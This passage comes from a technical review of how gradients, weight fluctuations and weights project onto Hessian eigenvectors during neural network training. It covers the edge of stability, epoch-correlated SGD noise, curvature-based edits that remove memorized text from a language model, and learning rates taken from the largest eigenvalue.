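Song and colleagues give the unsquared ratio here as 0.999. The sharp direction has almost all of the gradient but less than a third of the remaining loss, and SGD cannot remove that share of the loss. From (0.01, 0.5), the gradient part of one step would lower the loss along x by 0.0095, but the noise raises it by 0.0125 on average. The two effects balance when x is typically about 0.0115 away from zero, so this is an ordinary point for SGD to visit. Along y, a step lowers the loss by only 0.000025, but these decreases add up. Halving y takes about 6,900 steps, and the scatter in x shrinks as y does.

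A top-only update therefore stops making progress once the sharp direction reaches this balance, because y no longer changes. A bulk-only update makes the same progress as the full update, without the jitter. In the neural networks, the weights also stayed close to the switching point under top-only SGD, but moved away from it at similar rates under SGD and bulk-only SGD. Song and colleagues picture the loss as a valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downward, where SGD bounces between the walls as it drifts along the floor.

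The first-order argument fails because it ignores the curvature term, which acts on the noise as well as on the gradient. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, work out when a restricted update lowers the expected loss on a quadratic. If σᵢ² is the noise variance along eigenvector i, the learning rate must satisfy

η < 2 Σ gᵢ² / Σ λᵢ(gᵢ² + σᵢ²)

with both sums over the directions that the update keeps. At (0.01, 0.5), the limit is 0.000077 for the sharp direction and 0.4 for the flat one. The actual learning rate of 0.0001 lies between them, so on average top-only steps raise the loss and bulk-only steps lower it. Deng and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever the top share is below a critical value, which approaches 1 as the gap between the sharp and flat curvatures grows. Near convergence, the bulk's own noise can stop bulk-only updates from lowering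 the loss too.

### The stationary variance on a quadratic

The same balance can be worked out for any number of eigenvectors. Along one of them, SGD multiplies the displacement x by 1 − ηλ and adds noise with variance η²σ². Once the variance V of x stops changing, it must satisfy

V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²σ²

which gives V = ησ² / (2λ − ηλ²), or approximately ησ²/(2λ) when ηλ is small. The gradient component is λx, so its mean square is λ²V ≈ ηλσ²/2.

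Now suppose that the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, σ² = cλ. The displacement variance is then ηc/2 in every direction, and the mean squared gradient component is ηcλ²/2. The noise contributes one factor of λ, and the slope of the loss contributes the other. For the invented spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10 and 100,000 of 0.001, this gives very different top shares for quantities from the same run:

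| Quantity | Proportional to | Ten sharp directions | 100,000 flat directions | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared displacement | 1 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Noise variance | λ | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Loss above the minimum | λ | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Squared full gradient | λ² | 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.99% |

If the noise were equally strong in all directions, each squared gradient component would be proportional to its eigenvalue λ, and the top eigenvectors would still account for 50% of the gradient's squared norm, about 5,000 times the share expected by chance. So a high share for the full gradient is poor evidence that the noise itself is concentrated in those directions.

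These figures assume a fixed Hessian and enough time for every direction to reach its stationary variance. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharp directions in the example settle in a few dozen steps, but the flat ones need on the order of 50,000. Until then, the flat directions keep some of their initial displacement, which adds to the bulk gradient and lowers the top share below 99.99%.

Deng and colleagues also prove that the top share first falls and later rises if the weights start far from the minimum along the sharp directions. They confirmed this in simulations with 50 sharp directions out of 500, where the final share moved closer to 1 as the curvature gap between the sharp directions and the rest widened. Gur-Ari and colleagues' networks started with a small top share, so the initial fall is not a general feature of training.

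### The edge of stability as another cause

Even without mini-batch noise, the gradient in full-batch gradient descent can also align with the top subspace if the learning rate η is large enough. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches the stability limit, 2/η, and then hovers at or just above it. The weights oscillate along the top eigenvector, and the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods.

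One of their examples is a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which puts the sharpness limit at 2/η = 200. After sharpness crossed this limit, oscillations along the top eigenvector grew for about 215 steps before the loss spiked, and then training recovered. In another run, they lowered the learning rate at the edge of stability from 2/200 to 2/300, and sharpness immediately began to rise toward the new limit of 300, so the higher learning rate had been holding it down. With extremely small steps, the limit is so high that sharpness can rise much further. In a VGG network trained this way, it went from 6.3 to more than 2,200.

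On a quadratic, the oscillations would grow forever. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why they don't in a neural network. The next term in the Taylor expansion of the loss is cubic, and an oscillation along the top eigenvector makes this term push the weights in the direction that reduces sharpness. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector and s the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form,

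x → −(1 + ηs) x

s → s + η(a − bx²/2)

Here ηa is the amount by which ordinary descent raises sharpness per step, and b is the squared length of the gradient of sharpness. Suppose η = 0.01, a = 100 and b = 20,000. While x is tiny, s rises by 1 per step. When s reaches 5, x flips sign at every step and |x| grows by 5%. Once |x| passes 0.1, the cubic term lowers s by more than ordinary descent raises it, and at |x| = 0.2, s falls by 3 per step. When s drops below zero, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again.

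In this example, an oscillation of size 0.1 at a sharpness of 200 gives a gradient component of 20. If the rest of the gradient had length 1, the top share would be 0.998. This component does little to lower the loss, because a step from x to −x crosses the valley to the same height. The loss continues to fall along the other directions, and Damian and colleagues show that the path approximates descent with sharpness constrained to at most 2/η. Their analysis covers a single unstable eigenvalue, but real networks can have several.

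Song and colleagues also ran the restricted-update test in this regime, training their fully connected network with full batches and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient's top share rose to near 1 as sharpness reached the limit of 20. From step 2,500, top-only updates failed to lower the loss, while bulk-only updates worked as well as full ones. Here the update is the full gradient, so restricting it to the bulk removed most of it.

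### Deterministic and noise-driven limits in language models

With mini-batches, training can become unstable at a lower learning rate than 2/λ because the curvature itself varies from batch to batch. Take a single direction in which the curvature has mean λ over the examples and variance v. A step on a batch of size B multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh, where h is the batch's curvature. The mean squared displacement stays bounded only if

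(1 − ηλ)² + η²v/B < 1, or η < 2λ / (λ² + v/B)

For λ = 1 and v = 99, the limit on the learning rate η is 0.02 at batch size 1, 0.18 at batch size 10 and 1.8 at batch size 1,000. With small batches, the limit is nearly proportional to the batch size B, so whether η exceeds it depends mostly on the ratio η/B. With large batches, the limit approaches its deterministic value of 2/λ, and increasing the batch size further barely raises it.

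Meterez and colleagues tested which of these limits applies to their 168-million-parameter language model. They froze Adam's preconditioner and the Gauss-Newton quadratic at a checkpoint. They then trained on this fixed problem for up to 10% of the token budget, with the learning rate and batch size multiplied by factors from ¼ to 4 and ten random seeds for each combination. At batch sizes 1 and 64, whether training diverged depended mainly on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, as expected if noise sets the limit. At batch size 1,024, it depended only on the learning rate. Halving the original learning rate always made training stable, so no run's original learning rate was more than twice its stability limit.

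*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* reaches a different conclusion about small batches. It tests models of up to 787 million parameters, after removing the instability caused by negative curvature. In one example, the remaining quadratic was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate. This sensitivity was common but disappeared when the learning rate became small or the batch size fell below a threshold. Meterez and colleagues point out that the test simulated at most 50 steps, which is very little data when batches are small, so it may have missed instabilities that develop slowly. Their own runs covered a fixed number of tokens, which makes them the better evidence on small batches, although they used only one model size.

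The edge of stability also has a counterpart for Muon, an optimizer that evens out the singular values of each weight matrix's update. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies Muon without momentum in models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. A generalized form of sharpness leveled off, but this did not determine how successive updates lined up. With larger batches, each update came closer to reversing the previous one.

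### What the top part contributes to stability

*DOME* (2025) describes the sharp directions as a nuisance subspace whose influence an optimizer can reduce without harming learning. That fits the bulk-only experiments, but Song and colleagues also found that bulk-only SGD raised sharpness faster than ordinary SGD, while top-only SGD lowered it. In the full-batch runs at the edge of stability, bulk-only updates pushed sharpness above 2/η.

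This doesn't cause an immediate failure, because the updates no longer move along the sharpest directions. But a bulk-only step can still become unstable along the first eigenvector that the projection leaves in. On a quadratic, if the projection removes the top k eigenvectors, eigenvalue k + 1 must stay below 2/η for the steps to remain stable. This eigenvalue can also grow more easily, because the oscillations that normally restrain the sharpness are absent.

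Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, saw this kind of failure when they used bulk-only SGD for longer and at higher learning rates. Sharpness and the gradient norm kept growing, the increase affected the whole measured part of the spectrum, and at larger learning rates the loss often diverged. Some of their runs used bulk-only updates from the very first step. These are the test accuracies for a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the top eigenvectors estimated from 500 examples:

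| Learning rate | Ordinary SGD | 1 direction removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.7% | 39.6% | 39.0% | 38.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.05 | 39.7% | 39.4% | 35.1% | 38.1% | 18.1% |
| 0.1 | 40.8% | 41.1% | 39.7% | 29.7% | 29.4% |

At the lowest learning rate, removing the top directions had little effect on accuracy. At the higher rates, removing many of them could hurt accuracy, though the effect was irregular. In a convolutional network with a learning rate of 0.01, removing five directions cut accuracy from 55% to between 35% and 38%, while removing one, ten or twenty lowered it by at most two percentage points.

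The results also depended on when the switch from SGD happened. On MNIST, top-only updates that began at step 30 still reduced the loss until about step 50, and bulk-only updates reduced it more slowly than SGD during this early phase. Over longer training, bulk-only SGD reached a lower training loss than SGD from most switching points. When Zakarin and Singh switched to bulk-only SGD after 6,000 steps and raised the learning rate, the loss at first fell faster than under SGD at the same learning rate, but later became unstable.

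Scaling the two parts separately avoids the choice between keeping and removing the top part. *BSFA* (2025) did this after 4,000 steps of SGD. Changing the size of the top part hardly affected the speed of convergence, while changing the size of the bulk part affected it strongly. Zakarin and Singh used the update

θ → θ − (η/a) g_top − (η/b) g_bulk

with different divisors a and b. Larger bulk steps consistently gave lower training loss, but the best test accuracies came when the top part was relatively large. Combinations that favored the bulk could also generalize well, and the comparison used small networks trained on 5,000 images. It is modest evidence that the top part helps generalization, and stronger evidence that the bulk part determines training speed.

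### Momentum, SAM and Adam

Ordinary gradient descent applies the same learning rate to the top and bulk parts of the gradient, but momentum and Adam don't. To measure the difference, Song and colleagues defined an effective learning rate for each part. For the bulk, it is the dot product of the weight change θₜ − θₜ₊₁ with g_bulk, divided by ‖g_bulk‖². For gradient descent, this equals the learning rate η. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 full-batch steps, with the top value first and the bulk value second.

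| Optimizer | Transformer | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.0010 / 0.0010 |
| With momentum of 0.9 | 0.007 / 0.083 | 0.001 / 0.101 | 0.0010 / 0.0101 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 / 0.467 | 0.332 / 0.402 | 0.019 / 0.029 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 / 2.66 | 0.036 / 0.730 | 0.005 / 0.080 |

Momentum of 0.9 raised the bulk rate about tenfold. A gradient component that keeps its sign builds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the effect it would have without momentum, while one that alternates in sign largely cancels itself. Adam raised the bulk rate further, and runs with higher bulk rates trained faster. For the transformer, the top rates of the two versions with momentum had standard deviations more than three times their averages, so those two averages don't reliably indicate the rate at any single step.

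As a result, the updates of these optimizers align less with the top subspace. For the fully connected network, the unsquared ratio was between 0.5 and 0.8 with momentum (a top share of 0.25 to 0.64) and between 0.05 and 0.5 with Adam (a top share of 0.0025 to 0.25). Top-only versions of both optimizers still failed to lower the loss. SAM behaved more like full-batch descent at the edge of stability. Its updates aligned with the top subspace once sharpness reached SAM's own stability limit, and again only the version restricted to the bulk kept learning.

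Marjankowska and colleagues measured the alignment with each of the top three eigenvectors separately, averaged over training. The alignment was stronger for eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues and slightly weaker under SAM than under SGD. For Adam's updates, the unsquared alignment stayed below 0.1, where 0.1 corresponds to 1% of the squared length. They suggest that momentum is responsible, which fits the effective learning rates.

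Both studies used the eigenvectors of H, so the low shares in the top eigenvectors for Adam don't rule out high shares in the top eigenvectors of the preconditioned Hessian.

### Where a language model's remaining loss lies

Meterez and colleagues measured how the gradient was distributed over the preconditioned spectrum of their language model at the end of training, using Lanczos runs that started from the gradient. For each eigenvector they estimated gᵢ²/λᵢ, which is twice the remaining loss that could be removed along it under a quadratic model. In the part of the tail they could resolve, this quantity fell slowly with rank i, as i^(−β), with β between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the Hessian.

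When the exponent β is below 1, the many small contributions far down the spectrum add up to more than the few large ones at the top. With β = 0.15, including ten times as many eigenvectors multiplies the total removable loss by about seven. Theoretical work on power-law spectra commonly assumes that β is above 1, which would mean that the leading eigenvectors account for most of the loss.

The gradient is much more concentrated, because gᵢ² also contains the factor λᵢ. To see how far the two can differ, suppose the tail's power laws held for all 168 million eigenvectors, with β in the middle of its measured range and the reported eigenvalue exponents of 0.96 and 0.65.

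| | Gauss-Newton matrix | Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed β | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Gradient's top share for 8,192 eigenvectors | 74% | 72% |
| Their share of the removable loss | 0.02% | 0.4% |

These percentages, like the earlier shares of the trace, are illustrations calculated from the same power laws rather than measurements. The Hessian column also ignores negative eigenvalues. But the contrast doesn't depend on the exact figures. Even if most of the gradient lies along a few thousand sharp directions, most of the removable loss can be spread over millions of flatter ones.

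The removable loss is also spread more evenly across eigenvectors than the stationary calculation predicts. If the noise variance were proportional to curvature and every direction had settled, the removable loss per eigenvector would be proportional to λᵢ, which for the Gauss-Newton matrix means β = 0.96. The learning-rate schedule may be one reason for the difference, because when the learning rate falls, the noise-driven displacement shrinks quickly in the sharp directions but much more slowly in the tail.

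However, the loss in the tail may not be left over from the start of training. Meterez and colleagues fitted a constant plus a power of the number of training tokens to the loss curves of their tuned runs. In nearly all of them, the loss above the constant fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tokens. In theory, this excess loss falls at that rate when it comes mainly from sampling noise that averages out as training uses more data.

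## How the weights project onto Hessian eigenvectors

We can project three vectors onto the Hessian eigenvectors: the weight vector θ, its displacement between two points in training, and its fluctuation around its average late in training. Suppose a network has one sharp and one flat eigenvector, and training moves the weights' coordinates along them from (3, 4) to (3.1, 6), where each coordinate keeps fluctuating by about 0.01. The sharp direction then accounts for 21% of the final weight vector's squared length, 0.25% of the displacement's and 50% of the fluctuation's.

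### The prediction of equal variance

On a quadratic loss, the stationary variance of the weights along an eigenvector is about ησ²/(2λ), where η is the learning rate, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along that eigenvector, and λ is the curvature. If σ² is proportional to λ, the weight variance is the same in every direction. A direction with 100 times the curvature has 100 times the noise variance, but disturbances along it decay 100 times faster. Momentum β multiplies all the weight variances by 1/(1 − β), so they remain equal.

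If the weights fluctuate with equal variance in every direction, the share of the fluctuation that lies in the top Hessian eigenvectors equals the chance level. Kühn and Rosenow list several theoretical papers that derive equal variance, and one by Kunin and colleagues that also confirmed it in experiments.

Feng and Tu found a very different pattern in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020). They recorded the weights late in training and computed the principal components of the trajectory, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the weights varied along them. They then measured how flat the loss was along each component. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the flatness F is the distance between the nearest points on either side of the minimum where the loss reaches e (about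 2.7) times its minimum value.

The variance fell roughly as F⁻⁴, for different batch sizes and learning rates. In a quadratic valley, F is proportional to 1/√λ, so the variance grows as λ². A valley half as wide has four times the curvature, and the weights would have 16 times the variance along it. The reverse happens in a physical system at thermal equilibrium, where a particle wanders farther in a wider valley.

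### Noise that cancels within an epoch

Kühn and Rosenow trace part of this pattern to how training draws its examples. The standard calculation assumes that the noise is independent from step to step, but most training uses each example once per epoch, or pass through the data. If the weights stayed fixed, the mini-batch gradients in an epoch would average exactly to the full gradient, so their noise would sum to zero. If one batch pushes the weights too far one way, the rest of the epoch therefore pushes them slightly the other way.

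With M batches per epoch, the correlation between any two noise terms from the same epoch is −1/(M − 1). Two steps that are h steps apart fall in the same epoch with probability (M − h)/M. The covariance of the noise at the two steps is therefore C times

- 1 if h = 0,
- −(M − h) / (M(M − 1)) if h is between 1 and M,
- 0 if h is larger than M.

With M = 4 batches per epoch, the noise correlations between steps one, two and three apart are −1/4, −1/6 and −1/12. Counting both earlier and later steps, they add up to −1, which exactly offsets the noise's correlation of 1 with itself. With 1,000 batches per epoch, each correlation is at most 0.001 in size, but there are enough of them to still add up to −1.

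This cancellation affects the weights only in flat directions. Without momentum, a disturbance to the weights along an eigenvector decays over about 1/(ηλ) steps. In a sharp direction this takes much less than an epoch, so the effect of the early noise is gone before the later noise can offset it. In a flat direction the effect lasts longer than an epoch, so the later noise does offset it.

In a completely flat direction, the noise would move the weights away during each epoch and return them to the same point at its end. After t steps of the epoch, the variance would be η²σ²t(M − t)/(M − 1), which averages to about η²σ²M/6. With momentum included, the full result is approximately

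variance = ησ² / (2(1 − β)λ) if λ > λ_cross

variance = η²σ²M / (6(1 − β)²) if λ < λ_cross

where λ_cross = 3(1 − β)/(ηM) is the crossover curvature at which the two formulas agree. If σ² is proportional to λ, the variance is constant above the crossover and proportional to λ below it.

Kühn and Rosenow explain the crossover with two timescales. One comes from the loss and is (1 + β)/(ηλ) steps, so it is longer in flatter directions. The other comes from training in epochs and is (M/3)(1 + β)/(1 − β) steps in all directions. The shorter of the two determines how long weight changes stay correlated. The variance of the weights equals the variance of a single weight change times half this correlation time.

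This raises the fluctuation's top share above chance, but the share may still be small. In the invented spectrum from earlier, with ten eigenvalues of 10 and 100,000 of 0.001, equal variance in every direction gives a top share of 0.01%. With a crossover at 0.4, each flat direction would have 1/400 of the variance of a sharp one, and the top share would rise to about 4%.

### A test on 5,000 eigenvectors

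To test the theory, Kühn and Rosenow trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with 137,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 50 and momentum of 0.9. After 100 epochs it classified every training image correctly and had a test accuracy of 63%. They then trained it for another 20 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.0007 and projected the weights at each of the 20,000 steps onto the top 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors. The weights were still drifting at a nearly constant speed, so Kühn and Rosenow subtracted this drift before computing variances.

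With these settings, the crossover is at a curvature of 0.43, and only 35 eigenvalues exceed it. The smallest of the 5,000 eigenvalues is about 0.005, so the predicted variance along its eigenvector is about 1% of the variance along the sharp ones. The epoch timescale is about 6,300 steps, or just over six epochs.

The measurements fit the theory well. Averaged over the 5,000 eigenvectors, the noise had the predicted negative correlations. The variance of the weights was roughly constant above the crossover. Below it, the variance grew as λ^1.08, while the predicted exponent was 1. The variance of single weight changes, which should be proportional to the noise variance, grew with an exponent of 1.07. So the noise variance seems to grow slightly faster than the curvature, which would explain most of the discrepancy.

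The most convincing evidence is a control run in which the researchers drew each batch at random from the whole dataset, so that examples could repeat within an epoch. The negative correlations disappeared, and the variance stayed constant over a much wider range of curvatures. The variance still fell for the smallest eigenvalues, but there the correlation times were too long for a 20-epoch recording.

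The crossover and the longest correlation time also changed with the learning rate, momentum and batch size roughly as predicted. A ResNet-20 with 272,000 parameters gave similar results for its top 400 eigenvectors.

Lower variance in flat directions reduces how much the noise raises the loss. The expected increase is ½ Σ λᵢVᵢ, where Vᵢ is the variance along eigenvector i. For LeNet's top 5,000 eigenvectors, the predicted variances make this sum 62% smaller than equal variance would. Nearly all of these directions are below the crossover, and their small contributions add up to a large total.

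The theory covers only the end of training, near a minimum where the loss is quadratic. Over periods much longer than 20 epochs, the drift changes speed and could add variance in the flat directions. The cancellation also matters less when training uses each example only once, as it often does for language models. The epoch is then the whole run, so a direction flat enough to be affected would not have time to reach its stationary variance.

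### Why principal components exaggerate the trend

The theory predicts that variance grows in proportion to λ in flat directions, whereas Feng and Tu found growth closer to λ². Kühn and Rosenow attribute the difference to the use of principal components. These are the directions in which a particular recording varied most, so some have high variance by chance.

The effect can be large in high dimensions. Suppose the true variance is 1 in each of 2,500 dimensions. With 10,000 independent samples, random-matrix theory predicts that the measured variances of the principal components will range from about 0.25 to 2.25, a ninefold difference. The effect is larger for a training trajectory, because successive weights are so similar that thousands of steps are equivalent to far fewer independent samples.

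In a simulation with 2,500 dimensions and 12,000 steps, Kühn and Rosenow gave every direction the same curvature and the same noise. The variances were equal along the original axes but very unequal along the principal components. They then compared the two methods on the 450 weights of LeNet's first convolutional layer, where every curvature was below the crossover. The variance grew as λ^1.02 along the Hessian eigenvectors and as λ^1.54 along the principal components.

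The weights fluctuate more in sharper directions, as Feng and Tu reported, but the trend stops at the crossover, and principal components make it look steeper than it is. The journal version of the 2023 paper, *Anti-correlated noise in epoch-based stochastic gradient descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2025), adds "in flat directions" to its title.

Epochs may not be the only cause of unequal weight variances. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives them for linear networks from continuous-time equations for SGD. With one layer, the loss was equally flat along all the main directions of fluctuation, even though the variances differed. With two layers, the variance was larger in directions where the loss was less flat.

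### Displacement between two solutions

Two good solutions in the same valley tend to be close together along the sharp directions, because moving the weights even a small distance in those directions raises the loss a lot.

Li, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, trained networks that generalized poorly, then trained them further on the test data with a small learning rate. They projected the resulting change in the weights onto the eigenvectors of the Hessian at the first solution. The change was small along the top eigenvectors and tended to be larger along eigenvectors with lower curvature, both for a small network that fitted a one-dimensional function and for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The difference between solutions found with small and large batches was also small along the top eigenvectors.

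In the one-dimensional problem, Li and colleagues also moved the first solution toward the second, one eigenvector at a time. The test loss hardly changed when they closed the gap along the top eigenvectors, but it changed a lot when they closed it along flatter ones. They suggest that the top eigenvectors control slowly varying features of the network's output, which the training and test data share. If so, the first solution already has these features right, and the flatter directions control the finer details.

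### Removing part of the weight vector

Kühn and Rosenow also wrote LeNet's trained weight vector as a sum of components along the Hessian eigenvectors and removed the components one after another, starting with the sharpest.

| Eigenvectors removed | Share of all directions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63% |
| Top 35 | 0.03% | 54% |
| Top 5,000 | 3.6% | 44% |
| About 7,000 | 5% | 10% (guessing) |

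Accuracy fell by about a quarter of a percentage point for each of the first 35 eigenvectors, and by only about 0.002 points for each of the next 4,965. It then fell sharply after about 6,000 eigenvectors, where the curvature is far below the crossover. The weight vector has much larger components along these eigenvectors than a random vector would, which the researchers suggest may explain the sharp drop.

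Removing the weights' component along such flat directions can ruin a network because low curvature only means that a small step has little effect, and the removed component is large. For example, the two-weight network f = w₂w₁ with a target of 1 has a minimum at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5. The curvature there is 4.25 along (0.5, 2) and exactly zero along (2, −0.5). Removing the weights' component along the flat direction leaves w₁ = 0.24 and w₂ = 0.94, and the output falls from 1 to 0.22. The loss stays at its minimum only along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and a long straight step in the flat direction leaves that curve.

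Because the removals were cumulative, the network had already lost its components along the 6,000 sharpest eigenvectors when accuracy collapsed. Removing only the components along eigenvectors 6,000 to 7,000 from the intact network would show whether they are essential by themselves.

The remaining accuracy also shows that some of what the network has learned lies outside the top subspace. In the simple classifier that Ben Arous and colleagues analyzed, by contrast, each class's weights end up almost entirely in the span of the top eigenvectors of their own Hessian block.

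### Large weights and the top subspace

Fernandez and colleagues asked whether the top eigenvectors mainly involve the largest weights. They computed the subspace overlap between the top k eigenvectors and the parameter axes of the k weights with the largest absolute values, using sketched eigenvectors for all but the smallest network.

The overlap was above chance in all four networks, at every checkpoint and for every k. In a 7,030-parameter network trained on shrunken MNIST images, it peaked shortly after initialization, then declined and leveled off well above chance. The ratio of overlap to chance was generally higher in larger networks and for smaller k, and exceeded 1,000 for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

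The overlap was still small. For k = 100 in the ResNet-18, a thousand times the chance level is only 0.009, so more than 99% of the top subspace's squared length would lie on other weights. This network had also trained for slightly less than one epoch, reaching a test accuracy of 17%. Differences between layers could explain part of the result, since a layer with both larger weights and higher curvature would produce some overlap. Repeating the comparison within each layer would test this.

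A high overlap doesn't imply that the weight vector has a large projection onto the top eigenvectors. For example, suppose the two largest weights are both 1, and an eigenvector has entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 for those weights and zero for all others. The eigenvector involves only the largest weights, but the projection of the weight vector onto it is zero.

### Keeping the high-curvature part of a language model

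The LeNet ablation removed the sharpest components first. In much larger models, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead kept the high-curvature part of certain weight matrices and removed the rest (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*). They needed thousands of directions per matrix, so they used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which approximates the Fisher matrix for one weight matrix at a time.

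Let a be the input to a weight matrix W, and d the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient with respect to W is then daᵀ, and its contribution to the Fisher matrix is the Kronecker product ddᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ. K-FAC replaces the average of these products with the product of the averages:

Fisher matrix for W ≈ average(ddᵀ) ⊗ average(aaᵀ)

For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, the Fisher matrix has 10¹² entries, but the two averages have only a million each. The edit has four steps:

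1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model and compute the two averages, drawing the labels from the model's own predictions.
2. Find the eigenvectors uᵢ of average(ddᵀ), with eigenvalues sᵢ, and the eigenvectors vⱼ of average(aaᵀ), with eigenvalues tⱼ. Each matrix uᵢvⱼᵀ is then a direction in the space of W, with an approximate curvature of sᵢtⱼ.
3. Write W in this basis. Its component along uᵢvⱼᵀ is uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
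4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen fraction of the total, and set the others to zero.

For example, if the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 for one factor and 4 and 1 for the other, the four curvatures are 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first is 72% of the total, so a threshold of 60% keeps only that component.

Merullo and colleagues edited the open language model OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature in two MLP matrices in each of three late layers. They tested the model on passages from its training data that it could continue word for word for 48 tokens, and on famous quotations that it could complete exactly. They compared the edit with two others. One removes the smallest singular values of the weight matrices without using curvature. The other, BalancedSubnet, is trained on examples of memorized text to select which weights to switch off.

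| | Unedited | K-FAC edit | Singular-value edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the K-FAC edit raised the loss by 0.18. The K-FAC edit removed memorized text that it had not targeted, whereas BalancedSubnet mostly removed the kind of text it had seen. But the singular-value edit did almost as well as the K-FAC edit, so these results don't show that curvature is essential. The K-FAC edit had a clearer advantage on quotations in the model's 1-billion-parameter version, where it reduced exact recitation to 28%, compared with 40% for the singular-value edit.

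The K-FAC edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA, with a source text provided | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

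In one word problem, the edited model's reasoning was the same as before, but it added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the rarest kinds, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. BalancedSubnet damaged arithmetic less, scoring 61.0% on GSM8K.

Removing the flat components improved an image classifier's accuracy. Merullo and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter vision transformer on ImageNet with random labels for 10% of the images, which it could fit only by memorizing them. Removing the flat components from its first and last MLP layers reduced the share of these images that it gave their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share it labeled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, while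 the singular-value edit raised it only to 67.8%.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Removing flat directions removes memorized text, even though earlier studies had found that the loss of a memorized example is unusually sharp. Merullo and colleagues' explanation is that each memorized example has its own sharp directions, while the Hessian and the Fisher matrix average over the whole dataset.

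Suppose that each of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 100 along a private direction that affects no other example, and that all of them have a curvature of 1 along one shared direction. Averaged over the dataset, each private direction has a curvature of only 0.1, while the shared direction still has a curvature of 1. Averaging dilutes the curvature of the private directions. The researchers describe these directions as largely canceling, which is less accurate because Fisher curvatures are never negative. The outliers in a classifier's spectrum arise in a similar way, from gradients shared by many examples of a class.

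Flat directions can therefore matter. A small step along one hardly changes the average loss, but a large step can still ruin a network, as in LeNet. A direction that barely affects the average loss can also be essential for reciting a particular quotation, recalling a rare fact or doing arithmetic. Whether losing it is harmful depends on what it encodes. In the vision transformer, much of what the flat directions encoded was wrong labels.

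It is less clear why arithmetic depends on low-curvature directions. The model may have memorized many individual sums, or it may use a precise general mechanism that is needed for few tokens in the dataset. Either would produce low curvature on average, and Merullo and colleagues note that their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

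## Uses of the top eigenvectors

Setting a learning rate requires only the largest eigenvalue, and plotting the loss requires one or two eigenvectors. But tracing a prediction to training examples and estimating a model's uncertainty both involve dividing by the eigenvalues, so directions with small eigenvalues can matter more than the top eigenvectors.

### Learning rates from the largest eigenvalue

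In *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors* (1993), LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter proposed setting a network's learning rate to 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. On a quadratic loss, a step at this rate removes the displacement from the minimum along the top eigenvector. The rate is half the stability limit of 2/λ₁.

They estimate λ₁ by power iteration with a running average, so they don't need a full pass through the data for each step. The procedure starts with a random vector w and repeats three steps, using a new training example each time:

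1. Compute the example's gradient at the current parameters, and again after moving them a small distance a in the direction of w.
2. Divide the difference between the two gradients by a. The result is approximately the example's Hessian times w/‖w‖.
3. Replace w with (1 − c)w plus c times this result, where c is a small constant such as 0.01.

The direction of w approaches the top eigenvector, and its length approaches λ₁.

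LeCun and colleagues checked the estimate of λ₁ on a digit classifier with 1,278 parameters, for which they could compute the full Hessian. The estimate agreed with the exact value to within 1%, and fewer than 200 examples were enough to get within 10%. Depending on the initial weights, λ₁ was between 80 and 250, so the predicted learning rate, 1/λ₁, was between 0.004 and 0.0125. For this network and one with 23,860 weights, the predicted rate was very close to the best one over the first five passes through the data.

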